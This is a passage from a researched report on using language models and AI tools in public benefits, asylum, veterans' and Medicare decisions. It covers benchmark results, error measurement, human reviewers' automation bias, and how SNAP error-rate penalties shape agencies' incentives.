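| NotebookLM (Google) | 90% | 8% | – | – |

With the basic prompt, the systems deferred in only 15% of incomplete cases on average. They did worst when a single fact was missing, presumably because those cases look most like complete ones. GPT 5.2 deferred in 70% of cases missing four facts, while Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM deferred in 7% of cases missing one.

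Sonnet 4.5 denied the claim in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases (68%), although none of them contained a fact that disqualified the claimant. Denying a claim without the evidence to do so is at least a procedural error. Some of the people denied this way would have been entitled, though in other cases the missing facts might have shown that the claimant did not qualify.

The basic prompt was to give a "clear determination" in one paragraph, with no mention of deferring. This probably made the results worse, and a new official given the same instruction might also have guessed. The detailed instructions helped, but there was a trade-off between deciding and deferring. GPT 5.2 deferred in 90% of incomplete cases, up from 30%, while its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. Some claimants would therefore wait even though the office already had everything it needed to decide.

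### A checklist before the decision

To escape this trade-off, Afane and colleagues split the work into steps. Their method first retrieves the relevant passages of law and guidance, and then calls a language model several times:

1. The first call turns those passages into a checklist of requirements, without assessing the case.
2. The second compares each requirement with the facts. It quotes the passage that satisfies the requirement, or marks the requirement as unaddressed.
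3. The third reviews that work and judges whether any remaining gap could change the outcome.

If facts are still missing, the system returns "inconclusive" and lists them. In the pay-cut example, an official would get a note to find out whether the worker had objected.

With Sonnet 4.5, the method was right in 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones. The same model was right in only 8% of incomplete cases with the basic prompt, so an agency can't judge a tool by its model alone. Merging the separate final review with the second step cut accuracy on incomplete cases to 70%. The choice of model also made a difference, as the method leaned towards deciding with Gemini 3 and towards deferring with GPT 5.2.

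With so few questions, each 89% has a margin of error of five or six percentage points. A bigger limitation is that the researchers made the incomplete cases by removing facts from complete ones. They acknowledge that real files are messier, with vague statements, conflicting accounts and facts whose relevance is disputed. The questions and the checklists also draw on the same official guide, so a fact missing from a test case is likely to be one that officials following the guide would look for. The method accepts any stated fact that nothing else in the case contradicts, so it would not catch an unchallenged false statement.

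### How often real claims need more facts

Real claims may be incomplete more often than the ones in the test. In a trial with the same Colorado department, officials chose to ask for more facts in 87% of claims (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*). Afane and colleagues infer that the checklist's advantage over other methods would probably be even larger in practice.

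That is true of only some of the alternatives. The table applies the test's error rates to 1,000 claims, of which 870 are incomplete.

| Method | Incomplete claims decided anyway | Complete claims decided wrongly or deferred | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, basic prompt | 800 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT 5.2, detailed instructions | 87 | 42 | 87% |
| Checklist method | 96 | 14 | 89% |
| Always asking for more facts | 0 | 130 | 87% |

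The checklist's lead over Sonnet 4.5 with the basic prompt grows from 47 to 71 percentage points, but its lead over GPT 5.2 with detailed instructions shrinks from 9 points to 2. A system that never decided anything would do about as well as GPT 5.2, so overall accuracy is as misleading here as it was for the office that refused everybody. An error limit for such a tool would need separate figures for incomplete claims that it decides and complete claims that it needlessly delays.

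The 87% is only a rough guide. It comes from claims by people who had quit their jobs, and officials sometimes ask for facts that turn out not to matter.

Asking questions can also improve the final answer. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests models' advice to claimants about American food assistance, rather than decisions on their claims. In its June 2026 study, letting models ask follow-up questions raised their average score from 28% to 53%, while letting them search the web raised it only to 33%. But questions take up claimants' time. An earlier benchmark, *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025), set models the goal of working out someone's eligibility in as few exchanges as possible.

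Claude Opus 5 had the best score on Vals AI's leaderboard in October 2026, at 77%. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 71%. GPT-6 Sol scored 57%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67%. A newer model can evidently do worse on a particular programme, so an agency would have to repeat its tests whenever the supplier changed the model.

### Two runs, two different rankings

A system that decides claims should also give the same answer each time it is given the same file. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues tested this in *Street-Level AI* (2025) on the records of 1,584 households that had sought help with homelessness in St. Louis. Housing is scarce there, so services rank households by need, using scores from official questionnaires. Ranking households is different from deciding who is entitled to help, but it requires a similar reading of people's circumstances.

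The records could not leave a secure computer system, so the researchers used two small models that could run on it, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. Both were already old by August 2025, when the study appeared. Each model compared households two at a time and picked the one in greater need, and the researchers combined those choices into a full ranking. They then repeated the whole procedure. In the table, 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

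| Households | Llama, first run against second | DeepSeek, first run against second | Models' rankings against the main official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.19 to 0.12 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.20 to 0.22 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.06 |

A household near the top of Llama's first list could easily have been near the bottom of its second. The questions that best predicted a household's place also changed between runs, and some of them were ones the household had left blank.

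Disagreement with the official score is weaker evidence of error, because critics say the score is biased and oversimplifies people's needs. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also checked which households had received intensive housing help. For single adults, the main official score ranked a household that got help above one that did not 69% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama, about 52% for DeepSeek and 50% for random guessing. For families and young people, neither the official scores nor the models did better than 57%. Caseworkers could only offer housing that was available, so no ranking could have predicted their choices very well.

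Larger models were more consistent in a simpler test. The researchers gave eight of them, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, ten pairs of household profiles and asked about each pair ten times. Each model usually gave the same answer to the same pair, but the models differed in their priorities. Given only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, GPT-3.5 almost always favoured the household at higher risk, while the other seven favoured the one at lower risk. An agency that bought one of these models would therefore also have been choosing whom to help first, perhaps without realising it.

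### Newer models on disability and insurance

*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 professionals and seven models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on fictional cases of autism, ADHD and dyslexia. The test was based on the work of Polish disability boards, and its main question was whether the person needed constant or long-term help because of a limited ability to live independently. On average, physicians said yes in 3.7 cases out of ten, psychologists in 5.4 and the models in 3.6.

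The two professions gave similar ratings of how well people functioned, but they interpreted the legal test differently. Most physicians took "basic life needs" to mean activities such as eating, washing and dressing, while most psychologists included communication and relationships. Most of the models used the physicians' interpretation. If the psychologists are right about the law, a model could match every physician on a board and still wrongly reject claims from autistic people whose main difficulty is communicating. The study has no set of correct decisions to compare against, so it measures agreement rather than error.

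*InsClaimBench* (2026) tests models on 3,780 invented insurance cases with known correct answers. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48% to 73%. Kimi K2.6 was best at deciding whether to pay but came fifth of the six on decision and amount together. A benefits agency that tested only yes-or-no decisions would likewise miss every award that was too small.

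Insurance experts decided about 97% of a sample of claims correctly. Comparing the models with the experts favours the experts, because they had the text of the rules, while the models decided whether to pay from the claim file alone.

### What a fair comparison with officials needs

The model and the officials need to start with the same files and have the same chance to ask questions. An official can telephone an employer, so a model that must answer immediately has a harder task. Testers could let both request missing facts and give both any facts they find.

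Expert reviewers should then judge the decisions without knowing who made them, and apply the same definition of error to the model and the officials. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated with GPT-5 an experiment first run on judges, and kept the original study's definition of an error as a departure from the law. Marking a model against officials' past decisions would be unfair, because the model would be marked wrong each time it avoided an official's mistake.

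Each file should also go through the model several times, and to several officials, to show how often the answer changes.

Working conditions also matter, as the trial by Magesh and colleagues shows. Eight officials drafted follow-up questions for 200 real past claims, sometimes with help from a version of Llama 3 8B that the researchers had trained on the state's records. Quality reviewers then compared pairs of drafts without knowing where they came from. They preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions officials had originally sent, by 54% to 31%, although that sample was small enough for chance to explain the gap. But they also preferred the questions the trial's officials wrote without AI to the original ones, by 56% to 26%, and to the model's drafts.

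The officials in the trial may have been more skilled than average, and they had no backlog to clear. A comparison with past decisions is realistic if the agency would otherwise leave its staff under the same pressure, but it cannot show that buying the model is better than giving officials more time.

Reviewers don't have to reinvestigate every file to find out which side is more accurate. Suppose a model and a group of officials each decide 1,000 claims with a yes or no, and they disagree on 100. Reviewers find that the model was right in 60 of those and the officials in 40. The model's error rate is then 2 percentage points lower, whatever happened in the other 900 claims, because any mistakes there are shared:

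(60 − 40) / 1,000 = 2%

The margin of error is also about 2 points, so even 1,000 files can barely detect a difference of this size.

An error limit depends on the total number of mistakes, so reviewers would also have to check a sample of the 900 claims on which the model and the officials agreed. If 5% of those were wrong, each would have made another 45 mistakes. The model's error rate would then be 8.5% and the officials' 10.5%.

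| Study | Same files for people and models | Blind expert review | Same definition of error | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afane and colleagues | No officials took part | No | No officials to compare | None reported |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Real files, but caseworkers could know more | No | No, only past allocations | Two |
| Wodziński and colleagues | Yes, fictional cases | No | No right answers set | Three |
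| *InsClaimBench* | For a sample, but experts also had the rules | Experts did not see the reference answers | Yes | None reported |
| Magesh and colleagues | Yes, real claims | Yes | Same scale, but for questions rather than decisions | None reported |

None of these studies meets all four conditions. No published test appears to have had a current model and trained officials decide the same real benefit, disability or asylum claims. The trial by Magesh and colleagues comes closest, but it used a 2024 model, which only drafted questions.

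A proper test of a language model would use each file as it stood before the first official decided the claim. Published appeal decisions are a weaker substitute. Afsharrad (2026), in *ImmigrationReason*, assembled 12,375 American decisions, mostly on refused work-related visa petitions. In nearly 9,000 passages, the appeals office criticised the first official, so a researcher could test whether a model spots the same mistakes. But modern decisions state the result in the first paragraph, and a model could copy it. Deleting that paragraph would not be enough, because the appeals office wrote the rest knowing the result and chose which facts to mention. In *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026), two models that read 555 Canadian refugee decisions disagreed on the outcome only once, but they were reporting results that judges had already reached.

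## What happened when agencies put AI tools to work

Three large public bodies used AI tools on real cases before anyone had published a test of that kind. The Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses software to gather evidence for disability claims. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people who are disabled or aged 65 or older, pays companies to review some treatment requests with AI.

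All three rely on human reviewers to catch the tools' mistakes. The Home Office and VA have reported faster work, while many Medicare patients have waited longer. None has published figures that show whether its tool has led to more or fewer wrong decisions.

### Asylum summaries that specialists had already checked

The transcript of a British asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more. In 2024 the Home Office tested a language model that summarizes the transcript for the official who will decide the claim. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials in the same two offices. In the first, 60 officials received summaries and 15 worked without them. In the second, 45 received them and 15 did not. Across both trials, officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

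Officials with AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than those without. The Home Office reports this as a 32% saving, which implies about 49 minutes per case instead of 72. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group and found that similar shares met the standard. None of the faults they recorded in the decisions that fell short concerned the tool, and the Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed quality.

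The trial was too small to support much confidence in that conclusion. The evaluation does not give the number of decisions reviewed. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases and found about half of them satisfactory, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 11 percentage points. If the tool had made one more decision in 20 unsatisfactory, the trial would probably not have detected it. The reviewers also used the Home Office's ordinary quality scores, which seem to miss many errors.

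The summaries officials saw in the trial were also better than the model's output on average, because specialists read every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went ahead without a summary. The finding of no effect on quality therefore applies only to summaries that a specialist had approved. The 23-minute figure also excludes the time specialists spent checking.

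A faulty summary does not always lead to a wrong decision. If it omits the arrest of an applicant's brother, an official who reads the whole transcript will still learn about it. But to keep the pilot simple, the designers left out references to the transcript, so officials had to search the transcript to check a statement. Of the 26 users who answered a survey after the first trial, 23% (about six) were not fully confident in the information.

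None of the officials interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because an official who never learns of an omitted fact cannot know that its absence affected her decision.

The Home Office also tested a chat tool that finds and summarises its policy notes on the countries people flee from. The 50 officials who used it saved an average of 37 minutes per case compared with 30 who did not. Users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries.

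### The rollout and the legal objections

According to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), the policy search tool went into full use in July 2025 and the summaries in April 2026. Both run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Alsherif works for the Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation. In March 2026 the group published a legal opinion concluding that the tools are probably unlawful. The opinion is a lawyer's argument and does not bind the Home Office.

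Alsherif and Deen object that the Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses AI, and that applicants cannot see or correct the summaries of their interviews. This makes errors harder to find, since the applicant is the person most likely to notice a mistake in the summary. The Home Office has also not published its assessments of the tools' effects on equality and data protection, though it says in its evaluation that it completed the equality assessments. Alsherif and Deen want the Home Office to suspend both tools.

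In its defence, the government says that officials still decide every claim. The minister, Norris, told Parliament in April 2026 that officials must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding, and that quality reviewers check whether they have considered every document. Alsherif and Deen reply that officials do not have to compare a summary with its source.

Officials who follow the rule Norris described will have everything they need to catch a bad summary. However, the 23 minutes saved came from spending less time on transcripts. Some of that saving may be harmless, because a summary can help an official find her way around a transcript she then reads in full, but some may come from skipping pages. The pilot did not distinguish between the two, and an official with a productivity target has a reason to skip.

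The Home Office's evaluation had recommended continuous monitoring from the early stages of any rollout. On the day the summaries became operational, Norris answered that the arrangements for evaluating them were still "being set out".

### What Automated Decision Support does

VA's main tool works at an earlier stage of the claim. In July 2026, FedScoop reported, about 80% of the 600,000 pending claims for veterans' benefits were waiting for evidence. Automated Decision Support (ADS) does part of that work:

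1. It searches the veteran's file and federal records for relevant evidence, such as dates of service, blood pressure readings and prescriptions.
2. It compiles what it finds into a summary, and for some claims it shows which legal requirements the evidence seems to satisfy. For a Navy veteran, it might check whether the ship came within 12 nautical miles of a particular area.
3. An official looks for anything missing, decides whether the condition is linked to military service and sets a disability rating.

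The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, reported in May 2026 that ADS covered more than 170 diagnostic codes. A VA official told Congress that the AI "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim", according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*. The software that granted death benefits without human review handled a different kind of claim. VA had also planned a tool that would propose a rating for an official to approve, but told The War Horse it had paused the project indefinitely.

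### Faster claims and an accuracy rate of 94%

Between January 2025 and spring 2026, the average time the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) took to process a claim fell from 141.5 days to 80.7. VA also reported accuracy of 94.02%, its highest 12-month rate in two years, and gave automation much of the credit, according to MeriTalk. Mark Takano, the senior Democrat on the House veterans' committee, replied that VA had predicted in 2022 that claims would surge after Congress widened eligibility and then subside. The department had also trained thousands of new staff and made overtime mandatory.

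The 94% counts medical issues, and one claim can contain several. Counted by claim, accuracy was 83.31%. If a veteran claims for three conditions and VA has an independent 94% chance of getting each one right, the chance of an error-free claim is:

0.94³ ≈ 83%

Sandra Flint, a senior official, told Congress that the rate per claim hides the real problems because a single mistake makes the whole claim count as wrong. Managers do need the rate per issue to see which conditions cause trouble. But about one claim in six contains a mistake, which a veteran would not guess from reading that VA is 94% accurate.

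Both rates come from VA's own quality reviews. In NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026), Lisa Van Haeren, who directs audits for VA's inspector general, says her office finds a higher error rate than VA does. VA's reviewers use a limited checklist, while her auditors look for any departure from policy or law.

### Sixteen wrong blood-pressure decisions out of 60

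*Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (VA OIG, 2023) examined an early version of ADS. VA had started with veterans who wanted a higher rating for high blood pressure, because the criteria were objective. Inspectors reviewed 60 of the first 183 claims and found that 16 of the 60, or 27%, had been decided wrongly.

The 27% figure should not be treated as the tool's error rate. VA OIG attributed the wrong decisions mainly to guidance from VA's automation office about which readings mattered and when a veteran needed a medical examination. That guidance differed from the official manual, so officials who followed it could have made wrong decisions without any software. The inspectors also had no comparison group of claims decided without ADS.

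The summaries had serious faults of their own. They omitted some readings and medicines, got other readings wrong, and did not show whether a high reading came from a crisis such as a visit to an emergency room. Each included an instruction for officials to check the rest of the evidence themselves. This was sensible, but it meant the summaries did little to reduce the amount officials had to read.

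VA's own reviewers had reported 100% accuracy for summaries in which the inspectors found faults. A contractor later examined a set of summaries and found deficiencies in every one. VA's ordinary quality reviews had covered only three of the 183 decisions and found no errors in those three.

VA says it has since improved the software, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025, according to The War Horse. The 27% figure is therefore poor evidence about the current tool.

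### The reports of 2026

Newer reports contain no updated figure to replace the 27%. In July 2026, GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, testified to Congress about GAO's work on veterans' claims and AI. He warned that the opacity of generative AI could make errors harder to detect, and that VA had not fully implemented 15 of the 43 recommendations GAO had made on disability benefits since 2021. His testimony contains no error rate for ADS. Around the same time, a congresswoman said some staff had reported tools producing incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

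*As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), an investigation published in November, includes similar complaints from staff, who said that the tool makes mistakes that can delay benefits or lead VA to deny them. Jason Anderson, a former official, told The War Horse that ADS was "really hit or miss" and that he often had to find what it had missed. People who use the software every day are well placed to describe its faults, but they cannot establish how many wrong decisions it causes, because officials correct some of its mistakes and would have made others without it.

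Even if errors had demonstrably risen, that would not show how much of the rise the tool caused. NOTUS reports that VA has lost 2,400 claims processors under the Trump administration while holding the rest to demanding production targets. Hurried officials make mistakes with or without software, and they may also check the software's output less.

VA's published accuracy rates are just as ambiguous. They cover claims of all kinds, whether or not ADS helped with them.

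| | Medical issues decided correctly | Claims with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | About 97% | – |
| Low point, around 2024 | 90% | About 79% |
| Spring and summer 2026 | About 94% | 83% to 84% |

VA extended the tool to many more conditions over these years, so it could have contributed to the fall or the recovery. But the arrival of about 10,000 new staff could also explain the fall, and their gradual training could explain the recovery.

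The share of claims VA denied also rose, from 35% in fiscal year 2024 to 39% in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to NOTUS. In that quarter, VA completed nearly 30,000 more claims than in the same months two years earlier but granted 9,000 fewer. Weaker claims or hasty denials could explain this pattern.

VA could settle the question with an experiment that withholds the ADS summary from a random sample of claims. Reviewers would then assess those claims and a comparison group that had the summary, without knowing which were which. About 2,500 claims in each group would usually be enough to detect a change of three percentage points in the share of claims with errors. VA completed 3 million claims in fiscal year 2025, so the experiment would involve about one in every 600. The result would apply only to the version of ADS tested, and VA updates the software every six to eight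 weeks.

### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted prior approval

Medicare's tool affects people at a different point, when a doctor wants to treat them. Since January 2026, patients in six American states have needed advance approval for 13 services, including spinal injections for pain and an operation for broken vertebrae. The government suspects overuse or fraud in these services. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which are also on the list, had risen by nearly 700% in two years.

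KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* describes a process in which a doctor's office uploads medical records to a private contractor's website. The contractor's AI compares them with Medicare's criteria and can approve the request at once. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, requires a human clinician to review every denial. The contractor should reply within 72 hours, and the patient can appeal.

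Contractors can earn money from denials. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* cites a GAO finding that CMS calculates contractors' pay from requests that did not lead to a paid claim. A contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. CMS also scores contractors on timeliness and accuracy, but a low score cuts their pay by only 5% to 10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the agency.

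These safeguards may not be strong enough. Suppose that a contractor earns $100 for each denial that stands. If it makes 1,000 correct denials, it earns $100,000. If it also wrongly denies 500 other requests, and 10% of those patients appeal and win, it keeps its fee for 450 of them. Even after the maximum penalty for low quality, it earns about 30% more than before:

1,450 × $100 × 0.9 = $130,500

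Appeals alone would remove the incentive only if nearly everyone who was wrongly denied appealed and won. The example does not show that any company denied requests to increase its profits, and a company with a bad record could also lose its contract.

### Denials, delays and missing reversals

According to EFF, two of the contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved, and CMS ordered it to produce a corrective plan. A denial rate that high is a good reason to investigate, but some of the denied requests may have been for treatment that patients did not need.

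CMS would have to publish how many denials it reversed, and audit a sample of those that nobody appealed, to show how many were wrong. EFF's account of the records gives no reversal rate. The head of Humata Health, the contractor for Oklahoma, said its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval. That figure leaves out every request the company considered unsupported, which is where wrongful denials would be.

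Early approvals are also poor evidence of accuracy. Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was finished.

The evidence on delays is clearer. One request went unanswered for 83 days. At 16 hospitals in Washington state, patients waited two to four times longer for the affected procedures, according to Senator Cantwell's office, which used data from the state's hospital association. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* attributes some delays to a faulty website in Ohio and a billing mismatch in Arizona rather than to AI.

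Doctors also described denials that did not match the file. An Oklahoma radiologist told KFF Health News that the contractor refused an operation because the patient had numbness, although he had recorded four times that the patient had none. Doctors suspect that the AI invents or garbles information. The head of Humata said he had not heard of any such case. A tired person could also misread a file, but a clinician should have reviewed the denial before it went out, so if the radiologist's account is right, human review failed whether or not the AI made the original mistake.

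CMS maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, according to *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, a summary of the dispute by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS centre in charge of the trial, told KFF Health News that the trial aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care, and that contractors were clearing the payment backlogs. CMS noticed some of the problems early. Hanson reports that between January and March the agency wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials.

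### When reviewers catch errors and when they defer

How much a human reviewer helps depends on two rates. Suppose that a tool proposes decisions and a share *e* of them are wrong. Reviewers correct a share *c* of the wrong proposals, but they also spoil a share *s* of the right ones. Then:

final error rate = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *s*

If 9% of a tool's proposals are wrong, and reviewers correct two-thirds of those but introduce errors into 1% of the correct ones, the final error rate is about 4%. If they correct only a third, it is about 7%. If they correct none, it is about 10%, slightly higher than without review.

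Even experts sometimes correct very few of a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had planted wrong suggestions for 12 of the 50 images.

| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong |
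|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists had the evidence, since they could see the image. Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the wrong grade more than half the time. A benefits office with high staff turnover would probably be nearer the top of the table than the bottom, although reading a scan is a different skill from reading a claim.

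Officials do not always trust a machine more than a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually wary. The result does not rule out that people defer too much to both.

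Reviewers can be extremely deferential even when no AI is involved. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) investigated a 2024 allegation that a senior employee in VA's Philadelphia office was "blindly" approving hundreds of disability decisions a day. Approving 200 decisions in an eight-hour day leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. Requiring a person to sign every decision would not have prevented this, because the employee was already signing them.

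Officials' time and incentives therefore matter at least as much as their formal power to disagree with the AI. A VA official gets closer to her target by accepting a faulty summary than by spending time searching the file for a missing test result. Derek Debus, a lawyer for veterans, told NOTUS that this pressure gives some staff an incentive to click "approve" because the AI has found nothing wrong.

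The kind of mistake matters too, because omissions are harder to catch than false statements. If a summary gives page references, an official can check a false statement against the page cited. To notice an omission, she has to read the rest of the file, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

One remedy is to make reviewers form a provisional view before they see the AI's answer. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded their own view first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Such a rule could therefore lead reviewers to correct a larger share of bad proposals but also to reject a larger share of good ones. It would also use up most of the time that a summary saves.

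Agencies can test how well their staff check AI summaries. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into their X-ray displays, and a claims office could similarly plant errors in summaries. Suppose the Home Office planted a false statement in each of 100 summaries and an omission in each of another 100, then recorded which errors officials caught before any decision took effect. If they caught 85 of the false statements but only 30 of the omissions, the Home Office would know that their checks were a much weaker safeguard against omissions. Officials who knew about the test might check more carefully than usual, so they would probably catch somewhat fewer errors in their ordinary work.

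## Error limits governments already set

From October 2027 most American states will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits, and each state's bill will depend on its error rate. A few other benefit programmes have numerical limits on errors. Most of these limits give less weight to wrongful refusals than to wrong payments, and some ignore outright refusals. The main rules on government use of AI apply to refusals as well as grants, but set no numerical limit.

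### How the SNAP payment error rate works

State reviewers take a sample of households that receive SNAP and work out what each should have received. A state reviews about 1,000 cases a year and ignores discrepancies within a tolerance of $58 a month, according to APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), a guide from the association of state human services agencies. The rate is a ratio of dollars:

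payment error rate = (dollars overpaid + dollars underpaid) / dollars paid out

Overpayments and underpayments add up instead of cancelling out, and a $300 mistake weighs three times as much as a $100 one.

A state has an obvious reason to mark itself generously, so federal reviewers check part of its sample again. The federal regulation, eCFR's *Determination of State agency program performance*, then corrects the state's average overpayment:

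*y′* = *y* + *b* × (*X* − *x*)

Here *y* is the average overpayment that federal reviewers found in the rechecked cases, *x* is the average the state found in those same cases, and *X* is the average the state found in its whole sample. The coefficient *b* measures how much the federal finding tends to rise when the state's finding rises by a dollar.

A state might find an average overpayment of $10 in its whole sample and $9 in the rechecked cases, while federal reviewers find $13 in those same cases. If *b* is 1, the corrected average is $14. With an average benefit of $200, the overpayment rate is 7%, compared with 5% by the state's own figure. If the same calculation gives 1.5% for underpayments, the total error rate is 8.5%.

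This total includes mistakes by claimants as well as officials. But the error rate counts only households that received benefits, so an eligible family that got nothing doesn't affect it.

### What a state pays for missing 6%

The national SNAP payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in wrong payments (USDA, 2026). Until now the federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits, but a 2025 law makes states pay up to 15% of the cost (USDA, *SNAP Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025*, 2025). The table combines the payment bands listed by No Kid Hungry (2026), a campaign against child hunger, with the number of states in each band from Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003-24*.

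| Payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays | States, fiscal year 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6% | 0% | 9 |
| 6% to 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to about 13.3% | 15% | 13 |
| Above about 13.3% | 0% for now | 6, plus Washington, D.C. |

The counts may change, because states can choose to use their 2026 rate instead.

The last row exists because Congress gave the states with the highest error rates extra time before they must pay. Alaska, whose rate was over 23%, will pay nothing in 2028, while a state at 13% will owe 15% of its benefit costs. States whose 2026 rate is at least 13.34% could have their payments delayed until fiscal year 2030, according to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026). A state just below that threshold could therefore save money by making more errors.

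The bands are also too narrow for the samples used to measure states' error rates. The Hamilton Project's *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* calculates that a state with a measured rate of 8.5% cannot be reliably distinguished from one at 7.1% or 10.9%. If each paid out $1 billion in benefits, the state at 7.1% would owe $50 million, the one at 8.5% would owe $100 million, and the one at 10.9% would owe $150 million.

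An older penalty, which remains in force, makes more allowance for chance. It applies only if there is a 95% probability that a state's rate was above 105% of the national rate, for at least the second year in a row. The amount is:

liability = benefits paid × (error rate − 6%) × 10%

A state that paid out $1 billion with an error rate of 12.5% would owe $6.5 million under this formula, compared with $150 million under the new law. The older limit is relative, so it rises when error rates rise across states. For 2025 it is about 11.2%, nearly twice the 6% threshold Congress chose for the new payments.

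### How refusing eligible people can lower the rate

In a hypothetical state, 1,000 eligible households receive an average of $200 a month. Of these, 900 have steady incomes, and the state overpays 30 by $100 and underpays another 30 by $100. The other 100 have irregular wages, and the state overpays 40 by $100 and underpays another 40 by $100. The state then requires weekly payslips from the irregular earners. Half of them fail to keep up and lose their benefits, while errors among the rest are as common as before.

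| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Households receiving benefits | 1,000 | 950 |
| Benefits paid each month | $200,000 | $190,000 |
| Overpayments plus underpayments | $14,000 | $10,000 |
| Official payment error rate | 7% | 5.3% |
| Benefits lost by eligible households | $0 | $10,000 |
| Error rate if those losses counted as underpayments | 7% | 10.5% |

The state's share of the cost falls from 5% to nothing, although more money is now going astray than before.

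The separate national error rate for refusals, terminations and suspensions was 38.34% in fiscal year 2025, according to the North Carolina health department's *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026). State rates in the same summary ranged from about 6% in South Dakota to 75% in Georgia. These figures include faulty notices as well as wrong decisions. States pay no penalty for wrongly refusing or ending benefits, according to *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026). Even this measure could miss the 50 households in the example, because reviewers can mark a refusal as correct if the state may lawfully demand a document and the household does not send it.

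*Reducing SNAP Error Rates* also shows how the incentive could carry over into software. It uses quality review data from 2017 to 2023 to model why reviewers find payment errors, with the aim of helping states lower their rates without disrupting aid to eligible people. Because data on payments contain no examples of wrongful refusals, a model trained on them can only predict which recipients are likely to have errors in their benefits. If an agency used such a model to choose whom to ask for more proof, it could lower its payment error rate without learning how many eligible people had dropped out.

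### Are states refusing more eligible people?

*State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing* (Corinth, 2026) discusses the 9.9% fall in SNAP caseloads between June 2025 and April 2026. Some of the fall was intended, because the 2025 law extended work requirements to older adults and removed exemptions for homeless people and veterans.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected 2.8 million fewer people to receive SNAP in an average month of fiscal year 2026 than in 2025, and assumed that the cost shift would have no effect before 2028. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026) projects a fall of about 4.5 million. The group, which campaigns against the cost shift, thinks the most likely reason is that states have already added paperwork and other barriers. That is plausible, but CBO may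 also have underestimated the effect of the work requirements, so the difference of 1.7 million people is not a count of wrongful refusals.

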